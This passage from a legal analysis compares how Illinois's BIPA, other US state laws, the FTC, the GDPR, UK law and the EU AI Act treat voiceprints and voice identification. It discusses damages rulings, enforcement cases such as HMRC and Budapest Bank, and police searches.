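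People rarely lose money when a company measures their voice, so few could collect the fixed sums if they had to prove a loss. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of the act is enough by itself to make someone "aggrieved" and entitled to sue. Stacy Rosenbach had sued after an amusement park took her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass.

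### One payment for each scan, or for each person

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the same court considered how many times a company violates the act when it collects the same trait repeatedly. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant and had to scan her fingerprint to open her pay stubs and use the computer. She alleged that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, a decade after the act took effect.

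White Castle argued that it could obtain the plaintiff's fingerprint only once, because it already had the fingerprint after the first scan. The court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that every scan without consent gave rise to a new claim, because the system had to capture her fingerprint again to compare it with the stored copy. Justice David Overstreet, dissenting, thought that she had lost her secrecy at the first scan and that later scans took nothing new from her, however many followed.

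The majority's description also fits voice verification, because the software has to compute a new embedding from every call. Overstreet's objection is weaker for voices than for fingerprints at work. An employer already knows its manager is at the restaurant, but a company that recognizes an unidentified caller learns from each new call who phoned, when and about what.

White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The majority replied that the act's wording was clear and suggested that legislators reconsider it. It also noted that a winner "may" recover damages under the act, so judges have discretion to award less, and it saw no sign that legislators meant to authorize an award that would destroy a business. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million. In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, truck drivers won $228 million from BNSF Railway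 in 2022. The judge set the amount aside the next year because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

Legislators took up the court's suggestion in an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. Under it, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, for which that person can receive "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

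#### A worked example: 10,000 callers

Suppose a company checks the voices of 10,000 customers without a written release, and each customer calls 200 times. The most a court could award for collecting their voiceprints is the number of people multiplied by the award, and multiplied again by 200 if every call counts:

| Award | One recovery for each call | One recovery for each person |
|---|---|---|
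| $1,000 (negligent) | $2 billion | $10 million |
| $5,000 (intentional or reckless) | $10 billion | $50 million |

If the company also sends the voiceprints to a supplier without consent, each customer may have a second claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, appears to count claims this way too. Its *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025) estimates that a company with 100 employees would face between $200,000 and $1 million in damages under the amendment, which is correct only if each employee can recover once for collection and once for disclosure.

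The limit has other gaps. A company that takes voiceprints from both phone calls and an app's microphone may be using two methods of collection, and each additional recipient may create another claim. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, add that the amendment doesn't expressly limit recovery for profiting from biometric data, failing to protect them or violating the rules on retention. A data broker that sold one person's voiceprint to 50 buyers could therefore have to pay that person more than once.

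Plaintiffs are unlikely to succeed in arguing that no two calls produce the "same" identifier because the numbers in an embedding change slightly between recordings. Two scans of a finger also differ slightly, and legislators wrote the amendment to stop damages from multiplying with each scan.

Companies with millions of users still face very large claims. If the Illinois users in the suit over Apple's Siri won $1,000 each, the total would be $2.6 to $3.9 billion, based on Apple's own estimate of how many there are. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against another group suit. The headline figure equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, so Apple could owe that much even if each person can recover only once. Apple may have a good defense, since a few days after refusing the appeal,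 the same court ruled for Samsung over face data that stayed on users' phones.

#### Whether the limit applies to older cases

On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* that the amendment applies to suits already under way, a question its text left open. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at the railroad's facilities. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed about $7.5 million. Under the amendment, he can recover at most $5,000 for the collection, unless the railroad used more than one method or his actual losses were higher.

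Illinois courts apply procedural changes to pending cases, but usually not changes to people's rights and duties. The Seventh Circuit classed the amendment as procedural because legislators had changed the section on damages and left the companies' duties alone. It read *Cothron* as settling when a claim arises, not how many awards a person must receive. The American Association for Justice (2022), a trial lawyers' group, had similarly argued in a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Cothron* that the question of damages was not before the court.

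The judges also relied on the words "at most". According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), they read the act's sums as a maximum. A judge could therefore award a caller less than $1,000, or nothing.

Illinois state courts may not agree with the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Clay*, which does not bind them. The Seventh Circuit thought it could predict the Illinois Supreme Court's view "with a high degree of confidence", as Ogletree Deakins quotes it. But several state courts had already held that the amendment did not apply to pending cases, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit On The Retroactivity* describes a federal judge who found that state and federal rulings overwhelmingly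 took that position. None of those rulings came from the state's appeals courts, which had yet to address the issue when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. *Clay* also does not bind the federal judge in California who is hearing Natalie Delgado's 2023 suit over Meta's voice recordings.

*Clay* may also push cases into state courts, which are not bound by it. Federal courts can usually hear a large group suit under state law only if more than $5 million is at stake. At $1,000 per person, that takes more than 5,000 people, whereas a few dozen employees with daily scans could reach that amount under the old rule. Duffy and colleagues note that the Seventh Circuit told the trial courts they might have to reconsider whether they had jurisdiction. A company that argues for the lower limit could therefore lose access to federal court.

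Experts still expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Suits have continued, however, and Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that a federal judge has since let employees of Universal Intermodal, one of the companies in the *Clay* appeals, sue as a group.

### Enforcement by state officials

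Texas's biometric statute covers voiceprints and requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing one for a commercial purpose. The consent doesn't have to be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. The statute exempts voiceprints that financial institutions retain.

In Texas, the maximum penalty for the 10,000 callers in the example would be $250 million if each person counted as one violation, and $50 billion if each call did. Meta and Google, which paid the largest sums, settled before a court had to choose between these readings.

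Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years, but that case concerned face recognition in Facebook photos, not voices. Google's $1.375 billion settlement with Texas in May 2025 did cover voices. Texas had alleged that Google Assistant collected voiceprints, including those of people who had never enrolled, and that Google Photos and the Nest Hub Max, a home display with a camera, collected face data. The settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, and Texas announced only one total, so nobody can tell how much Google paid over voices. Google admitted no wrongdoing, and no judge decided whether analyzing a bystander's voice to rule out a match creates a voiceprint under Texas law.

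Washington's 2017 biometric law applies when a company enrolls someone's biometric identifier in a database for a commercial purpose, but it excludes audio recordings and data generated from them. A company that searched old calls by voice could argue that the law doesn't apply because everything it used came from a recording. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers more, because it treats biometric data as health data and includes voice recordings from which someone could extract an identifying template. Individuals can sue under that act, but they must show an injury to their business or property, which would be difficult for someone whose voice a company only analyzed.

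Colorado added biometric rules to its privacy act in July 2025. They cover data that a company can process to identify someone, which resembles the capability test in Illinois, so an unnamed embedding could be protected in both states. Companies need consent and a written retention policy, and they generally have to delete the data within two years of the person's last interaction, a year sooner than BIPA's outer limit. The attorney general and district attorneys can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Individuals cannot sue, so they depend on these officials to enforce the rules.

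### Deletion orders and the Federal Trade Commission

No general federal statute regulates adults' voiceprints. The FTC relies instead on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2023 policy statement, it explained how it intends to apply that power to biometric information, which it defined to include voice recordings and any data derived from them that someone could reasonably use to identify the speaker. The FTC can therefore act without first deciding when a recording becomes a voiceprint. It also warned companies against secretly collecting biometric information and adopting biometric technology without assessing foreseeable harms.

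The policy statement is guidance, so a company does not break the law simply by ignoring it. The FTC has to prove an unfair or deceptive practice in each case, and a later commission can withdraw the statement. The FTC also has limited power to demand money. A first unfair or deceptive practice usually carries no civil penalty, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled out the main method the agency had used to recover consumers' losses in court.

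Deletion orders can cover algorithms as well as personal data. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face embeddings it had made without consent, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

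The main voice case, over Amazon's Alexa, rested instead on the federal rule on children's online privacy, which does carry civil penalties. In May 2023 the government alleged that Amazon had broken the rule by keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to honor parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. It also had to delete certain voice recordings and children's inactive accounts, and stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The order did not require Amazon to destroy Alexa's existing speech models. The complaint concerned how long Amazon kept recordings, so the case did not test whether Alexa could lawfully recognize a child by voice.

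Deleting voice embeddings protects the person recorded more than deleting the model does, although losing the model is a heavier penalty for the company. Deleting the model mainly takes away what the company gained. A company that destroyed a model trained on unlawful recordings could download another and search the same stored calls. If it kept the model but deleted the calls and the embeddings, it would need a new sample of the person's voice to identify them. An order that aims to stop identification therefore has to cover recordings, embeddings and the names attached to them.

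The children's rule already treated an audio file of a child's voice as personal information, and amendments that took effect in June 2025 added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, that can be used to recognize a person automatically. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. An online service for children under 13 generally needs a parent's consent before it collects a voiceprint, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. Parents cannot sue under the rule, but the FTC and state attorneys general can.

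### The dispute over private suits

Businesses say that BIPA awards bear no relation to harm. In its brief in *Clay*, the US Chamber lists a nursing facility, a popcorn maker and a family-owned event company among the defendants. Many used fingerprint clocks to keep accurate time records, and the Chamber blames their violations mostly on a difficult law rather than indifference to privacy. It says plaintiffs have filed more than 2,000 BIPA cases since 2017, and that state filings rose 65% in the two months after *Cothron*.

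The complaint about harm is persuasive in cases about fingerprint time clocks. An employee who scans a finger every morning knows what the machine is measuring, even if the employer failed to provide the required form. A meeting guest may not know that software is analyzing their voice, yet the act sets the same $1,000 for both. Also, by the Chamber's own count, only about 75 of the 349 suits filed in Illinois state courts in the year before the amendment were against small businesses.

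The brief's evidence about lawyers' fees is weaker. It cites a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, of eight major settlements in which each law firm received $11.5 million per case on average and each individual $506. The study compares one person's share with a firm's fee for representing everybody, so it does not show that lawyers take the vast majority of the money, as the Chamber concludes. If more than about 22,700 people collect $506 each, together they receive more than the firm. In Facebook's $650 million settlement over face recognition, around 1.6 million people claimed a share and the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15%.

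Lawyers' incentives can still distort a settlement. In July 2026 a federal appeals panel rejected a deal with the face recognition company Clearview AI. The judges thought the deal's main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large future payment, according to *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026).

Privacy groups answer that a law only officials can enforce will rarely be used. Several of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported Rosenbach's right to sue. A lawyer who worked on their brief called the result a "clear win for consumer privacy" on a blog hosted by the consumer group Public Citizen. Texas's record supports that prediction. Its statute dates from 2009, but the attorney general did not sue under it until 2022. Illinois courts, by contrast,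 had to decide what counts as a voiceprint because customers kept suing over drive-through orders and voice messages.

Officials can still have a large effect when they act. Meta paid Texas more than twice as much as Facebook's Illinois users received in their settlement. It also reportedly turned off Messenger's face filters in both states, which suggests that it took the threat from one attorney general as seriously as the threat from thousands of plaintiffs. But an attorney general with limited staff has good reason to pursue a company that can pay a billion dollars, so a regional call center or a small maker of meeting software has much less to fear in Texas than in Illinois. The Texas money also went to the state, not to the people whose faces or voices the companies had analyzed.

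### Whether one payment per person is enough

Under the 2024 amendment, a company can owe $1,000 for its first unlawful match of a caller's voice, but later matches of the same voice by the same method usually add nothing. The *Cothron* majority had worried about this, quoting the Seventh Circuit's remark that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations had no consequences.

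Suppose that checking a caller by voice saves a company 50 cents of staff time. After 200 calls from one person, the company has saved $100, so it profits from breaking the law only if its chance of having to pay $1,000 is below 10%. After 5,000 calls it has saved $2,500 and would profit even if it were certain to pay. Few people phone a company 5,000 times, but a smart speaker or meeting platform could easily match one voice that often.

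This calculation understates the law's strength for customers who deal directly with the company. These customers can sign a release in a few seconds, so the company can lawfully keep nearly all the savings, and even a small risk of paying $1,000 outweighs the trouble of asking them to sign. Every new customer adds another possible $1,000. A company that continues after someone sues also risks the $5,000 award and an injunction.

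Damages deter companies least where consent is hardest to get. A company that wants to search ten years of recorded calls cannot find most of the speakers to ask for consent, so it must either risk damages or give up the whole search. The speakers are also unlikely to discover the search. If the company expects only one in a hundred of them to recover $1,000, its expected cost is $10 a person, which a data broker or a fraud-detection company might be willing to pay.

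Returning to one payment per scan would not fully solve this problem. Once a company has computed embeddings for an archive, it can repeatedly compare them with one another without collecting anything more from the speakers. Even under *Cothron*, those later searches might not have counted as new violations. Legislators could instead allow one recovery for each year a company unlawfully keeps or uses a voiceprint. For the 10,000 callers, five years of negligent use would then cost up to $50 million. That is far below the $2 billion maximum under the old rule, but the company would save money by deleting the data sooner.

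## European and British law on voice identification

European data protection law treats a voice search as a separate use of personal data, which a company has to justify even if it recorded the calls lawfully years earlier. In Illinois, by contrast, a company that makes voiceprints unlawfully can often keep searching them without owing anyone more money. The main European statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept most of it after leaving the EU. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the software, but in July 2026 legislators postponed many of the rules that matter most for voice searches.

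### When a voice becomes biometric data

The GDPR's rules get stricter as a company does more with a voice:

1. A recording is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, as a customer's service call does. The company needs a legal basis to process it, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the caller's own interests do not override. It also has to tell callers what it does with their data.
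2. Under Article 4(14), personal data become biometric data through "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioral characteristics, if the results "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Storing a call involves no such processing, but computing a voice embedding probably does.
3. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies. The main exception is explicit consent. Others cover data that the person has clearly made public and tasks of substantial public interest that have a basis in law.

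The GDPR's definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) includes data that "allow" unique identification, which resembles the capability test in *Delgado*. But Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data only when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. A meeting app that computes voice embeddings only to tell "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" may therefore hold biometric data without needing an exception to the prohibition.

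EUI's *Biometric data regulation* calls the GDPR's definition of biometric data ambiguous, and a 2021 dispute illustrates the ambiguity. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, wrote in draft guidelines on voice assistants that voice data is "inherently biometric personal data". The European Banking Federation objected that the definition covers only data that allow or confirm unique identification (EBF, 2021). The banks had the better reading, because the definition also requires technical processing, and an unanalyzed recording has not gone through any.

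Speech researchers from ISCA SPSC-SIG, a group that studies security and privacy, went further and argued that no technology provides "unique identifiability", because every method of speaker identification is probabilistic. They are right that the methods are probabilistic, but regulators have not read "unique" to mean certain. Under that reading, Article 9 would cover no voice system, not even one in which customers deliberately enroll.

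The European Data Protection Board's final guidelines on voice assistants followed in July 2021, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection* (2021). A summary of the guidelines lists four purposes for which assistants use voice data: carrying out requests, improving the software, identifying the user and building a profile for advertising. A company can't assume that a user who asks for the weather has also agreed to the other three. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* explains that the draft required freely given consent for identification and an equivalent service for users who refuse. The draft also recommended keeping the voiceprint on the user's device.

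Bystanders are harder to deal with. In separate guidelines on video surveillance, the EDPB described a hotel that uses face recognition to spot VIPs who have agreed to it. The system also checks every other guest, so the hotel needs their explicit consent too. Applied to voices, that reasoning would support Julia Bloom Stebbins's complaint about Alexa and make it very difficult to run a smart speaker that checks every voice in the room.

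In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stored under a code instead of a name can be personal data for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case concerned written comments, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that receives voice embeddings without names. The same embedding could then have a different legal status at two companies, as in *Zellmer*. However, European law also counts singling someone out as identification, so a vendor that repeatedly recognizes the same unnamed caller would have difficulty arguing that its data are anonymous.

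### One archive of calls under both tests

Suppose a retailer with customers in Munich and Chicago has recorded its service calls since 2017 and stores them under the customers' names. The table compares the GDPR with BIPA, assuming the capability test applies. The answers are inferences from the GDPR's wording and the American rulings.

| What the retailer does with the calls | GDPR | BIPA |
|---|---|---|
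| Stores them | Personal data, but not biometric data | Possibly voiceprints, if the retailer's systems could match voices |
| Computes embeddings to separate the speakers | Probably biometric data, but probably outside Article 9 | Probably voiceprints, because the calls have names attached |
| Measures callers' emotions from their tone | Personal data, probably outside Article 9 | Depends on whether the measurements could identify the caller |
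| Searches them for one person's voice | Article 9 applies | Voiceprints of every speaker whom the software measures |

BIPA and the GDPR differ most in their timing. BIPA requires a release before collection, so if buying a matching tool turned old calls into voiceprints, the retailer could no longer comply. Under the GDPR, the retailer's obligations do not change until it decides to identify people with the tool. It then needs an Article 9 exception for that search, and it still has time to ask for consent. A caller who agreed years ago to recording for quality control has not agreed to the search, because consent under the GDPR covers only the purposes the company described. Most American wiretap laws do not require new consent for such a search.

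A test based on purpose also makes it easier to distinguish a data broker from a historian. Article 9 of the GDPR has an exception for archiving in the public interest and for historical research, if EU or national law provides for it and protects the people concerned. The GDPR doesn't apply to the dead. A broadcaster with an archive like the BBC's could therefore have a lawful way to find a politician's speeches without tracing everyone in the footage.

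A test based on purpose is weak because outsiders cannot see a company's purpose. A retailer could compute embeddings to separate speakers, keep them for years and quietly use them to recognize callers. A test based on what the embeddings can do would cover them from the start. Even before the retailer recognizes callers, though, the GDPR requires it to secure the embeddings and delete them once it no longer needs them for its stated purpose.

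### HMRC's voiceprints

In January 2017 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began asking callers to some of its helplines to record their voice as a password. Callers repeated a set phrase, and the system stored a voiceprint to verify their identity on later calls. Within about two years HMRC had collected seven million voiceprints and recorded 160,000 opt-outs, according to Biometric Update's *Biggest ever deletion of biometric IDs from a state-held database*.

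The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, about the voice ID system used by the tax authority, HMRC. The group had found that callers could avoid enrolling only by saying "no" three times, as GMAL reports, and that the system would still offer them a voice ID on their next call. The ICO explained in *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019) that HMRC had not told callers they could decline or given them a clear way to do so. HMRC therefore did not have adequate consent.

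The regulator also pointed to the imbalance of power between HMRC and taxpayers, according to ICAS's *HMRC’s worrying GDPR breach*. Someone who needs a tax refund may assume that refusing an instruction from the tax office will cause trouble. HMRC only explained that refusing would not harm callers when it published a privacy notice in July 2018 and changed its automated message that October.

On May 9, 2019, the ICO gave HMRC 28 days to delete every voiceprint for which it lacked explicit consent and to make its suppliers do the same, according to the law firm DWF's *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019) and its summary of the order. HMRC had to delete about five million people's data. It kept the voiceprints of 1.5 million callers who had said since October 2018 that they wanted to keep using the service, according to Silicon UK's *HMRC Begins Deleting Voice ID Data Of 5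 Million Users*. Many of the other five million had not used the service again, so they had not necessarily objected.

HMRC's callers knew that a machine was analyzing their voices, but the ICO still found that their participation did not amount to consent. Deleting the voiceprints at HMRC and its suppliers was a thorough remedy because it removed the means of recognizing people. But the ICO imposed no fine, and the callers received nothing. Under BIPA, a private company that negligently took five million voiceprints in Illinois could owe up to $5 billion, but the law doesn't cover state agencies such as a tax office.

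#### British law since 2019

Britain's version of the GDPR keeps Articles 4(14) and 9. The Data Protection Act 2018 adds conditions under which an organization can process biometric data without consent, including one for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. A bank that compares callers' voices with those of known fraudsters could try to rely on this condition, since fraudsters will not agree to the check. The bank would have to show that the processing was necessary and served a substantial public interest.

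The main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. They relax the limits on fully automated decisions, but not for decisions that rely on biometric data used to identify someone. The act also adds a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, for which an organization no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. An organization that relies on one of these interests to identify people by voice must still find an exception under Article 9.

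### Budapest Bank and the emotions of callers

Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, decided the best-known European case about voice analysis that did not aim to identify anyone. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the bank's software searched the recordings for keywords and estimated the speakers' emotional state. The bank used the results to choose which dissatisfied customers to call back and to rate its staff's work.

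On February 8, 2022, NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000. The bank's privacy notice mentioned neither the voice analysis nor its purpose, so customers had no real chance to object. The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and working efficiently, but NAIH rejected the way the bank had weighed that interest against its customers' interests. NAIH did not find the analysis unlawful in itself, according to William Fry's *Hungarian data protection authority issues largest fine to date to a bank*. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that NAIH ordered the bank to stop the analysis unless it could show a valid legal basis and a proper risk assessment, and to limit its monitoring of employees to what was necessary.

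According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, NAIH did not cite Article 9. This fits the purpose test, because software can detect anger without identifying the speaker. NAIH did cite the rules against reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose. A company that searches its old calls for a particular person's voice would face the same objection in addition to Article 9.

The result would probably have been different under American law. BIPA exempts banks, and the federal wiretap claim in *Lisota* failed because analyzing calls was part of the phone service. Under the GDPR, the bank had to justify analyzing the calls for emotions even though it was entitled to record them.

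### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates both the providers that develop AI systems and the organizations that use them. It defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR because it does not require that the data allow or confirm unique identification. It can therefore regulate emotion detection as a biometric technology even when Article 9 of the GDPR does not apply.

The Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines biometric verification as an automated one-to-one comparison with data that a person previously provided. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. When a customer phones a bank and asks it to confirm their identity, the bank is carrying out verification. If the bank also compares every caller with a list of suspected fraudsters, that comparison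 probably counts as remote identification, and both checks could run on the same call.

The amendments of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed several of the dates on which the Act's rules start to apply:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live identification by police; bans on some emotion inference, biometric categorization and scraping of faces | February 2, 2025 |
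| Marking of synthetic audio from new systems; notice to people who talk to an AI or whose emotions a system detects | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic audio from systems already on the market; ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including voice identification | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

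#### Live identification and later searches

The EU AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with limited exceptions. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, the country must first have passed a law that allows it.

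The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that a microphone connected to a voice recognition system can perform remote identification. But a publicly accessible space must be physical, so the guidelines exclude chat rooms and social media. Microphones in a railway station would fall under the ban. Software that matched voices on live phone calls probably would not, because a phone line is not a physical space either. The ban therefore suits cameras better than voice recognition, since people's voices are mostly captured on phones and online. Wiretap and data protection laws would still apply to the calls.

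Searching recordings afterwards is lawful under the Act, but the system counts as high-risk. Its provider must test its accuracy, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, but every search must be connected to an offense, a threat or a missing person. In most cases, at least two people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is sensible because searching a database of a million people can return a thousand wrong names.

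The European Commission's *Biometrics* page includes among its examples of high-risk systems software that matches recordings against a database of known voiceprints, and voice recognition that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Phone authentication by a bank is not on the high-risk list. The Commission treats the archive search more strictly because the people in the archive play no part in the search.

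None of these high-risk duties applies until December 2027, and some systems may be exempt for longer. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amendments, this also holds for new copies of the same model. A vendor could release voice search software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private companies. It would have to give up major improvements, a real disadvantage when the software in this field improves every year, but current software is already good enough to search a short list of names.

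#### Emotions and personal traits

Since February 2025, employers and schools in the EU may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission applies the ban to a call center that tracks its employees' anger by voice, and to software that detects the emotional tone of a team's video calls. A call center may still track its customers' anger, but it now has to tell them. Such systems will count as high-risk from December 2027.

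Budapest Bank could therefore no longer measure its employees' emotions, but it might argue that rating them by how angry their customers sound is still legal. An employer could also easily avoid the ban by transcribing the calls and having software judge employees' moods from their words, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data.

A separate ban covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The guidelines give the example of a system that "claims to be capable of deducing an individual's race from their voice", so a provider cannot defend itself by showing that its product does not work. The list does not include age, gender, accent or nationality. Shannon Carpenter alleged that McDonald's drive-through assistant inferred all four. A European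 restaurant could probably infer those traits without violating this ban, unless it used accent to guess a customer's race, but it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

#### Scraping voices from the internet

Article 5(1)(e) bans the use of AI to build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping of facial images" from websites or security cameras. It does not mention voices, and the guidelines state that the ban does not cover other biometric data, "such as voice samples". A company that downloads millions of podcasts and videos to build a searchable database of speakers therefore does not violate it.

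The GDPR probably prohibits that database anyway. Article 9 applies because the database's purpose is identification, and the company could hardly get explicit consent from millions of speakers. The company would probably not succeed in arguing that podcasters have made their voices public, because they published recordings, not templates for recognizing them elsewhere. The guidelines similarly reject the idea that posting a photo amounts to consent to a face database.

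The lack of a ban on scraping voices still matters, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell a scraping tool as well as to those that use one. The GDPR mainly regulates whoever processes the data, so a company that only sold voice-scraping software would be harder to stop. The GDPR's maximum fine is also lower, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, against €35 million or 7% under the AI Act. Legislators had good reason to start with faces, since Clearview AI had already built a database of scraped face images. Voice matching is now cheap enough that a company could do the same with voices, and extending the ban to cover them would take only a few words.

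#### Labels for synthetic speech

EU law requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it. New systems have had to comply since August 2, 2026, and older ones since December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, such as a recording that falsely appears to be a real person speaking, must disclose that it is artificial. Providers must also design voice agents so that callers know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The woman who phoned Domino's in California and thought she was speaking to an employee would have had a right in the EU to know that she was talking to an AI.

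These rules are meant to inform listeners, but criminals won't label their clones, and a hidden mark may not survive a phone line that strips out much of the sound. The rules also don't give the person whose voice was copied any say. A company can comply by labeling a clone that the speaker never agreed to. The main exception is the Act's ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban covers providers that intend such use and those that fail to take reasonable precautions against it.

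### Stronger rights, weaker enforcement

Ana, the bank customer in Chicago, probably could not recover from any of the three companies that handled her voice. She would have more rights in Munich. The GDPR has no exemption for banks or for the vendors that check voices for them. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there, even if the companies use servers in Virginia. The bank would need Ana's explicit consent and would have to offer another way to confirm her identity.

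The law is less clear for voice data on a person's own device. Samsung won in the United States because it had no control over the face templates on its users' phones. A manufacturer could not count on the same defense in the EU, because the Court of Justice has held that an organization can share responsibility for data it never sees if it helps decide why and how others process them. But the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. Someone who wears voice-recognizing glasses at a dinner party may not need the other guests' consent, whereas BIPA might require a signed release from each of them.

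European law falls behind in enforcement. SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine over data processing* (2022) reports that NAIH discovered Budapest Bank's software only while investigating something else. A later CMS survey, covering the regulator's 2025 report, still lists the bank's fine as Hungary's largest under the GDPR. Google's settlement with Texas, which covered voiceprints among other things, was about two thousand times as large. Foreign companies are harder to reach even when regulators act. France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and €5.2 million more the next year for failing to comply. In Britain, Clearview disputed the ICO's power over it for years, until a tribunal ruled in the regulator's favor in October 2025.

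The AI Act has not changed this much so far. Its bans have carried fines since August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented, with different authorities in each country. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts could read the bans more narrowly or broadly.

People can sue for compensation under the GDPR, but the Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that they must prove a violation harmed them. Even minor distress can be enough. Few people would go to court over one unlawful voice match if they might win a few hundred euros, and few lawyers would look for such cases. BIPA's fixed award of $1,000 gives people and lawyers a reason to sue. Europeans also have the right to ask any company, for free, what data it holds about them. A customer can use this right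 to find out whether a bank has their voiceprint. It is much less useful to someone whose voice is in a stranger's archive, because that person would not know which company to ask.

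## Voice identification by police, immigration and intelligence agencies

Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, covers private entities but not state and local agencies. A company that takes people's voiceprints without a written release may owe each of them $1,000, but a police department that does the same owes nothing under the act. A company that runs a voice system for a state or local agency may also be exempt as a government contractor.

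The Privacy Act of 1974, which applies to federal agencies, lists "a finger or voice print" among the identifiers that can make a file a protected record. The act requires agencies to publish notices about their record systems and limits whom they can share records with. But it protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies can exempt many of their files.

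The main limit on American officials is therefore the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Police who search for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, and a judge can issue one only if there is a fair probability that the search will find evidence. They need no warrant for actions that don't count as a "search", so the amendment's effect on voice identification depends on which steps count as searches: recording a voice, getting a recording from a company, or running it through matching software.

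### The sound of a voice

Secretly recording a private phone call is a search, so police generally need a court order to do it. The sound of the caller's voice has much less protection. In the early 1970s a federal grand jury in Illinois was investigating illegal gambling and had recordings from court-approved wiretaps. It ordered about 20 people to read a transcript into a recorder, so that investigators could compare their voices with those on the calls. One of them, Dionisio, refused to do so.

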